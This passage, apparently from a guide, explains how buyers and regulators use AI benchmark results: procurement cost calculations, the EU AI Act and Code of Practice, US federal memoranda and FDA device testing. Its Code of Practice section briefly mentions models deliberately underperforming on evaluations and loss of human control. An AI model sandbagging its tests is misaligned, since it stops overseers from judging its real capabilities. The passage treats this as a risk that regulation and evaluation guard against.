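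3. Ask the remaining vendors for their full test records.
4. Test the products on the buyer's own cases.
5. Write an acceptance threshold and a duty to retest into the contract.

Suppose a public agency receives 100,000 benefit applications a year and wants an AI assistant to read each one and assign it to a category, which determines who handles it and how soon. An officer now spends six minutes categorising each application, at $40 an hour, so the work costs $400,000 a year. Officers choose the wrong category for 2% of applications, and each mistake costs an average of $60 in rework and corrected payments, or $120,000 a year. A product is worth buying only if it brings the total, including its licence fee, below $520,000 a year.

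The agency should shortlist products using benchmarks that involve reading documents, since a high score in competition mathematics is weak evidence that a product will suit its work. It can drop products that are clearly behind but should keep those separated by only a point or two. It then asks the remaining vendors for the version and settings they tested, the results for each question, the number of runs and the cases they left out. If a vendor relies on an accredited laboratory, the agency should check that the accreditation covers this kind of test.

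### MLCommons' planned risk label

Many buyers have neither the time nor the staff to read such records. In February 2026, MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It has three parts:

- **Testing as a service.** Developers would run practice and official versions of private benchmarks before release.
- **A risk label.** It would condense the results into a form that non-specialists can use for purchasing and corporate governance.
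- **A global framework.** Others could use it to develop benchmarks for particular regions, languages and industries.

The MLCommons announcement is almost entirely about future plans. MLCommons opened a form for interested organisations and gave developers a contact address, but it did not announce a working service or a label on any product. It also invited buyers to start using "risk labels" in vendor assessments, which was premature because it elsewhere described the label as an aim. Buyers could already use the AILuminate benchmark and its grades. A vendor that advertises its participation in the programme should therefore be able to show an actual label and the test report behind it.

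A label would help buyers who can't study the test records and may otherwise rely on the sales material, but it hides differences that matter. If the label follows AILuminate's current grades, two chatbots labelled "Good" could differ threefold in how often they give violating responses. An overall label could also hide a weakness in the hazard that matters most to a particular buyer, such as medical advice for a hospital.

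A safety label would be most useful for shortlisting, with a link to the grade for each hazard, the language and the exact system tested. It would be a poor basis for choosing the winner because it wouldn't show, for example, whether the benefits agency's assistant can categorise an application.

### Why a strong general result may not transfer

The agency's documents may differ from those in the benchmark. Test documents are often clean electronic text, whereas applicants send photographs of creased payslips. The assistant will also depend on the agency's scanning software and document store. The wrong surrounding software can reduce a model's accuracy by far more than the difference between two vendors, as it did for the programming agent Devstral-2.

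A good average can also hide poor performance in one language. Suppose 12% of 100,000 applications are in Spanish, and the assistant gets 80% of those right and 95.9% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 94%, but 2,400 of the roughly 6,000 errors affect Spanish-speaking applicants.

Benchmarks usually count all mistakes equally, but the assistant may do much more harm by putting a family facing eviction in the ordinary queue than by marking a routine application as urgent. The agency should therefore count these two errors separately and set a stricter limit for the first.

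The value of a product also depends on how much of its output staff must check. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured this for six document tasks from financial services. Four models did each task three times in each of three configurations. In the plain configuration, the model just did the task. The "governed" configuration also required it to cite its sources, state its confidence and decline to answer if the document didn't support an answer. The "verified" configuration added a second pass for the model to check its own work.

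Of the 72 combinations of task, model and configuration, 57 passed a demonstration, meaning one fully correct run on one case. Only 32 of those also met Ahuja's criteria for use in production:

| Criterion | Threshold | Failures among the other 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 99% correct across all cases and repeats | 22 |
| Reproducibility | Identical output for identical input | 8 |
| Groundedness | At least 95% of cited passages occur in the source | 6 |
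| Detectability | Confidence separates right from wrong answers, with a score of at least 0.70 | 15 |

The detectability score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 the stated confidence doesn't help tell them apart. Some combinations failed several criteria. Low accuracy was the most common problem, but three combinations failed only because their answers changed between runs, which a single demonstration can't reveal.

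Accuracy varied greatly by task. The models scored 100% on extracting fixed fields, such as a fund's management fee, and 79.9% on reconciling accounts. They scored 88.9% on assigning clients to regulatory categories, which is closer to what the benefits agency needs. One open model scored 92.7% over all tasks but only 31.9% on reconciliation, so a buyer who wanted it for reconciliation would have learned almost nothing from its average.

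Ahuja then estimated how much of the output people would have to check, starting with the answers in which the model was least confident, to leave no more than 1% wrong. Staff would have to check 100% of the plain configuration's output, because it gave no confidence ratings to help them decide what to skip. The share fell to 49% for the governed configuration and 44% for the verified one, which took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain one. Neither was more accurate than the plain configuration, but their confidence ratings let staff check the answers most likely to be wrong and skip others.

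Ahuja calls the verified configuration the only one that failed to hold the 1% limit. This overstates a small difference, since the verified configuration stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 cases and the governed one in 17. The study is also fairly small. Its thresholds reflect one practitioner's view, and the agency's own officers, who are right 98% of the time, would fail the first threshold. Four of the tasks used artificial documents cleaner than real ones, so real products may need more checking.

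### What errors cost at the agency's volume

Suppose the agency has two products left on its shortlist. Vendor A's assistant is 95% accurate but gives no confidence scores, so officers must check every output. Vendor B's is 94% accurate, and officers check only the half of its outputs in which it is least confident. In a pilot, that half contained 5,500 of every 6,000 errors. Each check takes three minutes and costs $2, and officers catch 90% of the errors in the outputs they check.

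| | No assistant | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | – | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Staff cost | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Errors that remain | 2,000 | 500 | 1,050 |
| Cost of those errors, at $60 each | $120,000 | $30,000 | $63,000 |
| Annual total before the licence fee | $520,000 | $230,000 | $163,000 |

With vendor B's product, 500 errors remain in the unchecked half, and officers miss another 550 in the checked half. The product is less accurate than vendor A's but saves the agency $67,000 more a year.

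The ranking depends on the cost of an error. If an error costs c dollars, the two products cost the same when

200,000 + 500c = 100,000 + 1,050c,

which gives c ≈ $182. Above that, vendor A's product with full checking is the better choice. A tax office and a child-protection service could therefore use the same test results and reasonably buy different products.

The ranking also depends on how well B's confidence predicts its errors. If it did not predict them at all, the unchecked half would contain about 3,000 errors instead of 500. Officers would miss another 300 in the other half, leaving 3,300 errors and raising B's total to $298,000. B would still be 94% accurate, so an ordinary accuracy score would not show the difference.

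Officers may also become less careful after seeing the assistant get hundreds of applications right. If they caught only 60% of the errors in the applications they checked, A's total would rise to $320,000 and B's to $262,000.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Two versions of a product can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different applicants. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, November 2026), a University College London study, used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. The study tested eight reasonable configurations, which differed in details such as the examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned before answering, and compared their outputs with labels assigned by people. It also ran one configuration five times without changes.

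The accuracies ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But different configurations gave different labels to 24.3% of the questions. Each alternative's labels differed from the default's in 5.0% to 11.6% of cases, compared with an average of 2.8% between repeat runs with nothing changed. If changing the agency's prompt had a similar effect, 5,000 to 11,600 applications a year would move to another category, perhaps with no change in accuracy.

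Agreement between the configurations did not prove that a label was correct either. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and the human coders gave another. On some of these, the coders may have been wrong or either label may have been defensible. The coders filed one MP's question about a refuge for women fleeing violence under crime, while three configurations filed it under social welfare.

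Two of the findings affect what a buyer should ask a vendor. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% without any change to the labels. A vendor that drops "ambiguous" cases from its test could gain as much, so the agency needs to know what the vendor excluded. Yorke also applied a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person for review. The rule flagged 41.0% of answers in one configuration and 0.9% in another. At the agency's volume and $2 a check, review would cost $82,000 a year with the first configuration and $1,800 with the second, but the second would leave nearly all its errors unchecked.

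GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent. The comparison between configurations and unchanged runs is also imperfect because the two sets of runs took place about five months apart. The review rule used a score that was not always the model's confidence in its final answer, particularly when the model reasoned first, so the extreme figures may partly reflect how Yorke extracted the score. But a vendor could make the same mistake in its own product, and a buyer would discover it only by testing the review rule.

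### Designing the agency's own test

In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for such tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, for organisations that want to build their own assessments. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The organisation puts an AI system through a set of "Events" and uses "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the qualities it wants to measure. The comment period ended on 6 October.

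Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes the four stages. The agency might apply them like this:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The agency sets its objective, which is to cut costs without sending more applicants to the wrong queue.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses what to measure, such as accuracy in each language, the usefulness of the stated confidence and the time officers need for a check. It then designs one Event with past applications and another in which officers work with the assistant.
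3. **Apply and measure.** It runs both Events. In the second, it plants wrong categories among the outputs and counts how many the officers notice.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the purchase and what they leave open.

The planted errors would replace two guesses in the cost calculation, the 90% catch rate and the three minutes per check, with measurements.

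The draft has no standard list of tests and no pass mark, so a claim that a product "passed TEVV-Athlon" would be meaningless. According to Marks, a risk consultant, NIST warns that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target, and recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real use. Marks fears that organisations will turn the method into another checklist. The method also lets an agency that is eager to buy design an easy test, and agencies that design their own tests can't compare results. A standard benchmark is better in that respect, so an agency has reason to use one alongside its own test.

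For the first Event, the agency could take 2,000 past applications, with enough Spanish applications and enough poor scans to report results for each group separately. It should check the old categories, because Ahuja found that two models had lost marks for correct answers when one answer key was wrong. Two officers could categorise each application independently and then settle their differences. This would take at least 400 hours and cost $16,000, less than a quarter of the annual cost difference between the two vendors.

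The agency should also use one set of cases to choose the confidence level below which officers check an output, and another set to test that level. If it chose the level after seeing the errors on the test cases, it would underestimate how many outputs need checking. In Ahuja's governed configuration, the share to be checked was 40% when the level was chosen with hindsight and 49% when it was not.

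### The acceptance threshold and the duty to retest

For vendor B, the most important figure is the error rate in the outputs that nobody checks. The pilot suggested 1%, and the agency decides that it can't accept 2%, which would add 500 errors and $30,000 a year. If half of the 2,000 test applications go unchecked, it has 1,000 outputs to judge by. The contract could say:

> The agency will accept the system if no more than 12 of 1,000 unchecked outputs are wrong.

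A system with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test only about 4% of the time. A system with a rate of 1% is good enough but would still fail about 21% of the time, and a vendor whose system fails will probably ask for a second attempt. The agency can agree if it uses new cases and a stricter limit, because each extra attempt also gives a bad system another chance to pass.

A smaller test would be much less fair. With 200 unchecked outputs, the agency would have to allow no errors to get similar protection, and a system with a true error rate of 1% would pass only 13% of the time.

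The contract should also require a retest on fresh cases after any change to the tested configuration, and let the agency return to the previous version if the new one fails. Because vendors don't always announce changes, officers could also check a random sample of 100 outputs each month that would otherwise go unchecked, at a cost of about $400 if they categorise each one from scratch. If the agency investigated whenever a sample contained four or more errors, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of months while the error rate stayed at 1%, and would detect a rise to 5% within a month about 74% of the time.

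### What US federal rules require

US federal agencies already have to do some of this. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), covers solicitations issued from 30 September 2025. When agencies evaluate proposals, they must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must also let them monitor performance regularly, for example every three or six months.

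An agency must use data it has defined itself for its independent evaluations. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then ask for results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The memorandum only encourages agencies to require that new versions meet a performance standard before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if they don't.

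Contracts also must not prohibit an agency from sharing the vendor's test methods and results internally, but a vendor could still try to forbid the agency to publish them.

The second OMB memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), concerns large language models and carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. These cards often include benchmark scores. Agencies may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and for its scores on honesty or accuracy. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

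Neither memorandum names a benchmark or sets a minimum score. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is fair if an agency reads only the vendor's card, but M-25-22 still requires the agency to test before it buys, where practicable.

Both memoranda were still in use in autumn 2026. In October the Pentagon issued template wording for applying M-26-04 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The larger change came on 19 October, when a new AI contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, became mandatory. The clause temporarily departs from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking is to follow.

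*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and suspend its use at any time. The vendor must report within seven days any change that makes the model's performance, truthfulness, bias or safeguards materially worse. The clause expressly covers AI tools for documents, so it would apply to an assistant like the one in the example if a federal agency bought it through GSA.

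In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) points out that the clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer, and recommends the same structure to private companies. Notice alone would not help the benefits agency much, because the agency needs access to the new model to run its 2,000 applications through it.

The clause also allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that nobody knows exactly what this means. A vendor that lost a contract over such a test would have a stronger complaint than one that failed a test with a published error limit.

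Agencies can try models on USAi, a shared platform run by GSA, before deciding what to buy. More than 25 agencies were using it in June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of 2026 (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). NIST and GSA are also preparing guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

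### The United Kingdom

UK guidance concentrates more on how public bodies should check their own use of AI, and it gives more practical advice on test design than either OMB memorandum. The UK government's AI Playbook says bodies should choose objective measures for assessing outputs but prescribes no common metric or threshold. A guide from the audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. The government's testing framework recommends checking whether similar prompts produce inconsistent answers and whether the system hands cases over to staff when it should.

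The UK testing framework also gives an example threshold, which requires reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The figure is only an illustration, but a hurried buyer might copy it into a contract. At 100,000 applications a year, a system that barely passed could produce almost 20,000 unacceptable outputs, ten times the number of mistakes the officers make.

The public may also learn less than the buyer. UK bodies describe their AI tools using a template that lets them leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models, so an outsider could not tell which published benchmark results apply.

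## Using benchmark results in regulatory filings

A company that puts a test score in a regulatory filing has to disclose much more than a UK public body, which can describe an AI tool to the public without naming the model. The company is also accountable for the score. In the United States, a company using the most common route to market for a medical device must state that its data are truthful and accurate and that it has omitted no material fact. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, will have to sign a declaration that the system complies with the AI Act, and keep it and the supporting documents for ten years after the system goes on sale.

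The regulator can also ask for more than the company chose to send. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can put a review on hold until the company answers its questions. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the European Commission's AI Office strong powers over some AI systems, including most chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can enter the company's premises, copy records and question staff. It can also send a "simple request" for information, which the company is free to ignore, but the Office can fine the company if it gives an incorrect or misleading reply.

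### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's main testing duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Rules | Position |
|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit assessment | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
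| AI Act: general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary |
| FDA rules on medical devices | Apply now, though most of the advice on testing AI is non-binding guidance |

The high-risk rules also won't apply to many systems at first. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without preparing the test file that a competitor launching a month later would need. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

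### Accuracy and robustness under Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Robustness means the system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. A system that continues to learn after sale must be designed to limit the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs. The cybersecurity duty covers attacks such as corrupting the training data or feeding the system inputs designed to make it fail.

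The Act sets no minimum score and names no benchmark, although it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they have set in advance to suit the system's purpose. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject". If the vendor decides beforehand that at least 95% of qualified applicants must reach the interview pile, a result of 91% is a failure, and the vendor can't then switch to overall accuracy just because that figure is 96%.

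### What the technical file must contain

Providers have to set out this evidence in a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which for the hiring tool would include:

- the version of the tool and how it relates to earlier versions
- the origin and main characteristics of the training data, and the main characteristics of the test data
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, with an explanation of why the accuracy and other performance metrics suit this tool
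- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom employers will use it
- test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- any changes to the tool that the vendor has planned in advance, with the tests for them
- the plan for measuring performance after sale.

An investigator can use the signatures to see whom to ask when a figure turns out to be wrong. Requiring "all" reports means that a vendor that tested the tool five times could not file only the most flattering one. The requirement for group results would reveal if a tool was 96% accurate overall but much less accurate for applicants over 60.

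Customers will see the declared accuracy in the instructions but have no general right to the file. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system and signs the declaration without an outside examiner. An authority might not read the file until after a complaint or an accident, and a provider that expects this may prepare the file carelessly.

Smaller companies may present the same elements in a simpler form, which the Commission has to draw up. Outside examiners must accept that form.

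### What a missing standard means for a provider

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The published standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, so the hiring-tool vendor could not use it to decide how to measure accuracy.

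The vendor can still declare that its tool complies, but Annex IV requires it to describe in detail what it did instead and to list any other standards it used, such as the published part of ISO/IEC 42119. Using that standard would be useful evidence but would not give the tool the presumption of conformity, so the vendor would have to defend its choice of metric and sample size if an authority challenged them. In the meantime, the vendor can use official advice such as the *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which explains what the file should contain and how long to keep it.

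For some providers, a missing standard removes the option of assessing their own system. A company that sells remote face identification, for instance, may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are substitute rules issued by the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an assessor designated by national authorities. The European Union applies a similar condition to makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI, where the product's own law lets makers who follow standards avoid an outside assessment.

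The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

General-purpose models are already subject to the Act. The strictest duties apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate them and reduce the risks, but the Act gives little detail on how. The detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

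The Code is optional. Developers may demonstrate compliance by other suitable methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the Code gives less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because it brings no presumption of conformity, and under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so developers had none to follow.

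Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and to use state-of-the-art elicitation:

| Requirement | Meaning | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible within the test, without flaws in the method | Large enough samples, significance tests, reruns under varied conditions, checks that test items were not in the training data, and inspection of transcripts |
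| External validity | The result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test | A description of the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | A successful repeat by an independent party, or secure release of the data, code and methods to the AI Office |
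| Elicitation | The evaluator brings out everything the model can probably do | Records of the computing power, tools, prompts and extra training used |

Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 30 of 200 hacking exercises, or 15%. To show internal validity, the developer should report the 95% confidence interval, about 10% to 20%, and check whether the training data contained solutions to any of the exercises. For external validity, it would have to explain that no staff watched the practice networks for intruders, which probably made the exercises easier than real attacks. If an outside team ran the same code and also got about 15%, that would support reproducibility.

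Even if all this evidence is sound, the 15% could still be too low. If the developer stopped each attempt after 50 steps, but a criminal group would let the model work for a week, the test is a poor measure of the risk. The Code therefore requires developers to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, as well as the tools that ordinary customers will give it. It also requires them to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

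Developers' published reports describe some of these steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' models with this part of the Code, records flexible limits on output length in cyber tests. It also records pass@5 results for tests on weapons of mass destruction, a sensible measure for misuse because an attacker may need only one success in five attempts. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers developers more practical advice, with practices for each stage of a test from design to documentation.

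### Who may evaluate a general-purpose model

The Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a team testing for biological risk would need a biologist as well as programmers. It suggests a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field. Teams must also have enough time, which the Code considers to be at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Where appropriate, they get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal by the public version wouldn't show what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

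Developers must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed as safe. They may also go without if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

"Independent" means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and being free to reach one's own conclusions. The Code doesn't specify whether free computing power or free use of models, which some assessors accept, counts as financial dependence. It also doesn't specify how much access is "adequate", so a developer and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether a test complied.

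### The Model Report

The results go into a Model Report, which the developer must give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, it may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, compared its performance with people's. The developer can redact the AI Office's copy only on the basis of national security laws, and the public may get just a summary.

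For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help the Office notice obvious problems but will often miss rarer ones. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the attempts, five samples would include a spoiled one only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples, and should whenever a score seems surprisingly low.

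Developers must update the report when something undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, such as new tools for the model or evidence that a test was poor. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update before releasing that change. They must also update the report for each of their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. They must keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

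### When a low score helps the developer

In one part of the Code, a benchmark score can directly reduce a developer's duties. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions compared with a reference model already accepted as safe:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
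3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that would materially increase the risk.

A developer with such a model doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. Most benchmark rules aim to stop vendors from inflating their scores, but here the developer benefits from a low score. It could get a low score without obvious cheating by using a poor prompt, allowing too few steps or failing to notice that the harness cut off the answers.

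The comparison is also subject to sampling error. On a 500-item test where both models score around 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points if the errors are independent, so a more capable model could easily appear equal. Conversely, if the developer made no allowance for error, a new model exactly as capable as the reference would match or fall below it on all of ten such tests only about once in a thousand attempts. The Code lets developers disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, but also tells them to include a wide enough safety margin. A careful developer would publish its margin before running the tests, since otherwise it could choose one that gives the result it wants.

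### Performance testing for medical devices in the United States

The FDA examines most AI-enabled medical devices before companies may sell them. In the usual procedure, called 510(k), the company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo procedure instead, and the highest-risk devices need full premarket approval. A company may depart from the FDA's guidance on testing AI if it can satisfy the reviewers in another way.

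In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA asked companies to keep test data separate from training data and recommended taking the two sets from different clinical sites. Splitting one hospital's scans at random gives weaker evidence, because a model may learn to recognise that hospital's scanner and scans of the same patient may end up in both sets. The FDA also asked for confidence intervals and for separate results by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and by factors such as equipment.

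Measuring a device's accuracy reliably for each subgroup takes many more patients than measuring it overall. If a test includes only 30 people with the disease from one group, and the device detects it in 26 of them, its sensitivity for that group is 87%, give or take about 12 points. A doctor couldn't tell from the reported result whether the device works worse for those patients.

Companies would like to reuse test data, because collecting scans and paying specialists to grade them is expensive. In its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, reissued in 2022, the FDA discourages repeated use because developers may tune the software to the test. A company that wants to reuse data anyway should:

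- draw cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time
- retire images made with outdated equipment or methods
- set a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each case
- keep the cases from the algorithm's developers and give them only summary results
- log every use of the data, including who had access, the test conditions and the results.

These controls are similar to those for a hidden test set, except that the company holds the secret data. A log lets a reviewer see that the reported result came from, say, the ninth attempt. The FDA doesn't define a "small" limit, so a company should agree on one with the agency before it starts.

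### Tracing an eye-screening device

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, shows how much testing such a filing can involve. The software checks retinal photographs of adults with diabetes for more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Because it was a new kind of device, it went through the De Novo procedure, in which the FDA "grants" a request rather than "clears" a device. The FDA cleared later versions under 510(k).

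The company locked the algorithm before the trial, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs with a specified camera, and specialists at an independent reading centre determined who had the disease. The trial therefore tested the algorithm together with the camera and the people operating it, as they would be used in a clinic.

The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the 621 without the disease, a specificity of 89.5%. These figures cover 819 patients. Another 33 had usable specialist grades but no usable result from the software. A clinic would have to photograph such patients again or send them to a specialist. The remaining 48 did not complete the trial or had no usable specialist grade.

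A clinic also needs to know how often a positive result is right. In the trial, 173 of 238 positive results (73%) were right. If only 10% of a clinic's patients had the disease, the software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag about 87 patients with the disease and 94 without it in every 1,000 tested, so a positive result would be right only 48% of the time. The FDA's rules for this type of device require companies to report such predictive values, but the reported values can't provide the figure for each clinic.

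The FDA's public summary does not include the test images or the results for each patient, so an outsider can't check the specialists' grading or make a paired comparison with a competing product. The summary describes the 2018 version. A clinic buying the current product, now called LumineticsCore, should look up the filing for the version on offer.

### Changes approved in advance

A device maker normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is a poor fit for AI software, which companies may want to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without another submission.

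Under FDA guidance issued in December 2024, the plan has three parts: a description of each change, an explanation of how the company will make and test it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of an eye-screening device wants to support a second camera. Its plan might require photographs from 400 new patients, a sensitivity of at least 85% and no significant loss in any large subgroup. If the new version reaches only 82%, the company cannot release it under the plan. It also cannot use the plan to start screening for glaucoma, because the FDA approved only the camera change.

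The company must therefore commit to a pass mark before it sees the result, which makes the plan one of the stronger protections against choosing a favourable test afterwards. Test reuse remains a problem, because each retrained version would need fresh cases or carefully limited access to old ones.

Under a similar provision in the AI Act, changes that a provider planned and assessed from the start do not require a new conformity assessment. But for most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own plan, while in the United States an FDA reviewer has to accept it.

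### Would a public benchmark score be enough?

The three regimes rely on different people to judge the evidence:

| | FDA review | High-risk system under the AI Act | General-purpose model under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale | FDA reviewers | Usually the provider, with a notified body in some cases | The developer, usually after tests by outsiders as well as its own |
| What the regulator receives | An application before sale | The technical file, when it asks | A Model Report, normally by the launch date |
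| What outsiders can read | A public summary | The accuracy declared in the instructions for use | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |

FDA review gives a buyer the most assurance at the time of sale, because someone outside the company has read the evidence and could have refused permission. But it is slow, and equivalence to an older device may not be a demanding standard. Self-declaration is quicker and lets a provider choose tests that suit its product, but a weak file may go unread for years. Under the Code, the AI Office sees the evidence early but does not approve the launch, and the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

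A public benchmark score alone would not satisfy the FDA, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, or the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The FDA would want results for the device's intended patients and equipment, and a score on a public set of retinal photographs would not show whether clinic staff could take usable pictures. For a high-risk system, the score would cover only one of the many items in Annex IV of the Act and might use the wrong metric for the system's purpose. The Code accepts benchmarks as one method of evaluation but also requires open-ended testing, and a low score on a public test may only mean that the developer did not try hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities. Even under the Code's "similarly safe" rule, benchmark scores satisfy only one of three conditions.

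Face recognition probably comes closest to an exception, because NIST independently tests algorithms on secret images. A vendor could reasonably put its NIST results in an EU filing as evidence of accuracy. It would still have to test the complete product with its own cameras, lighting and match threshold, since the same algorithm could make far more mistakes at a badly lit station entrance.
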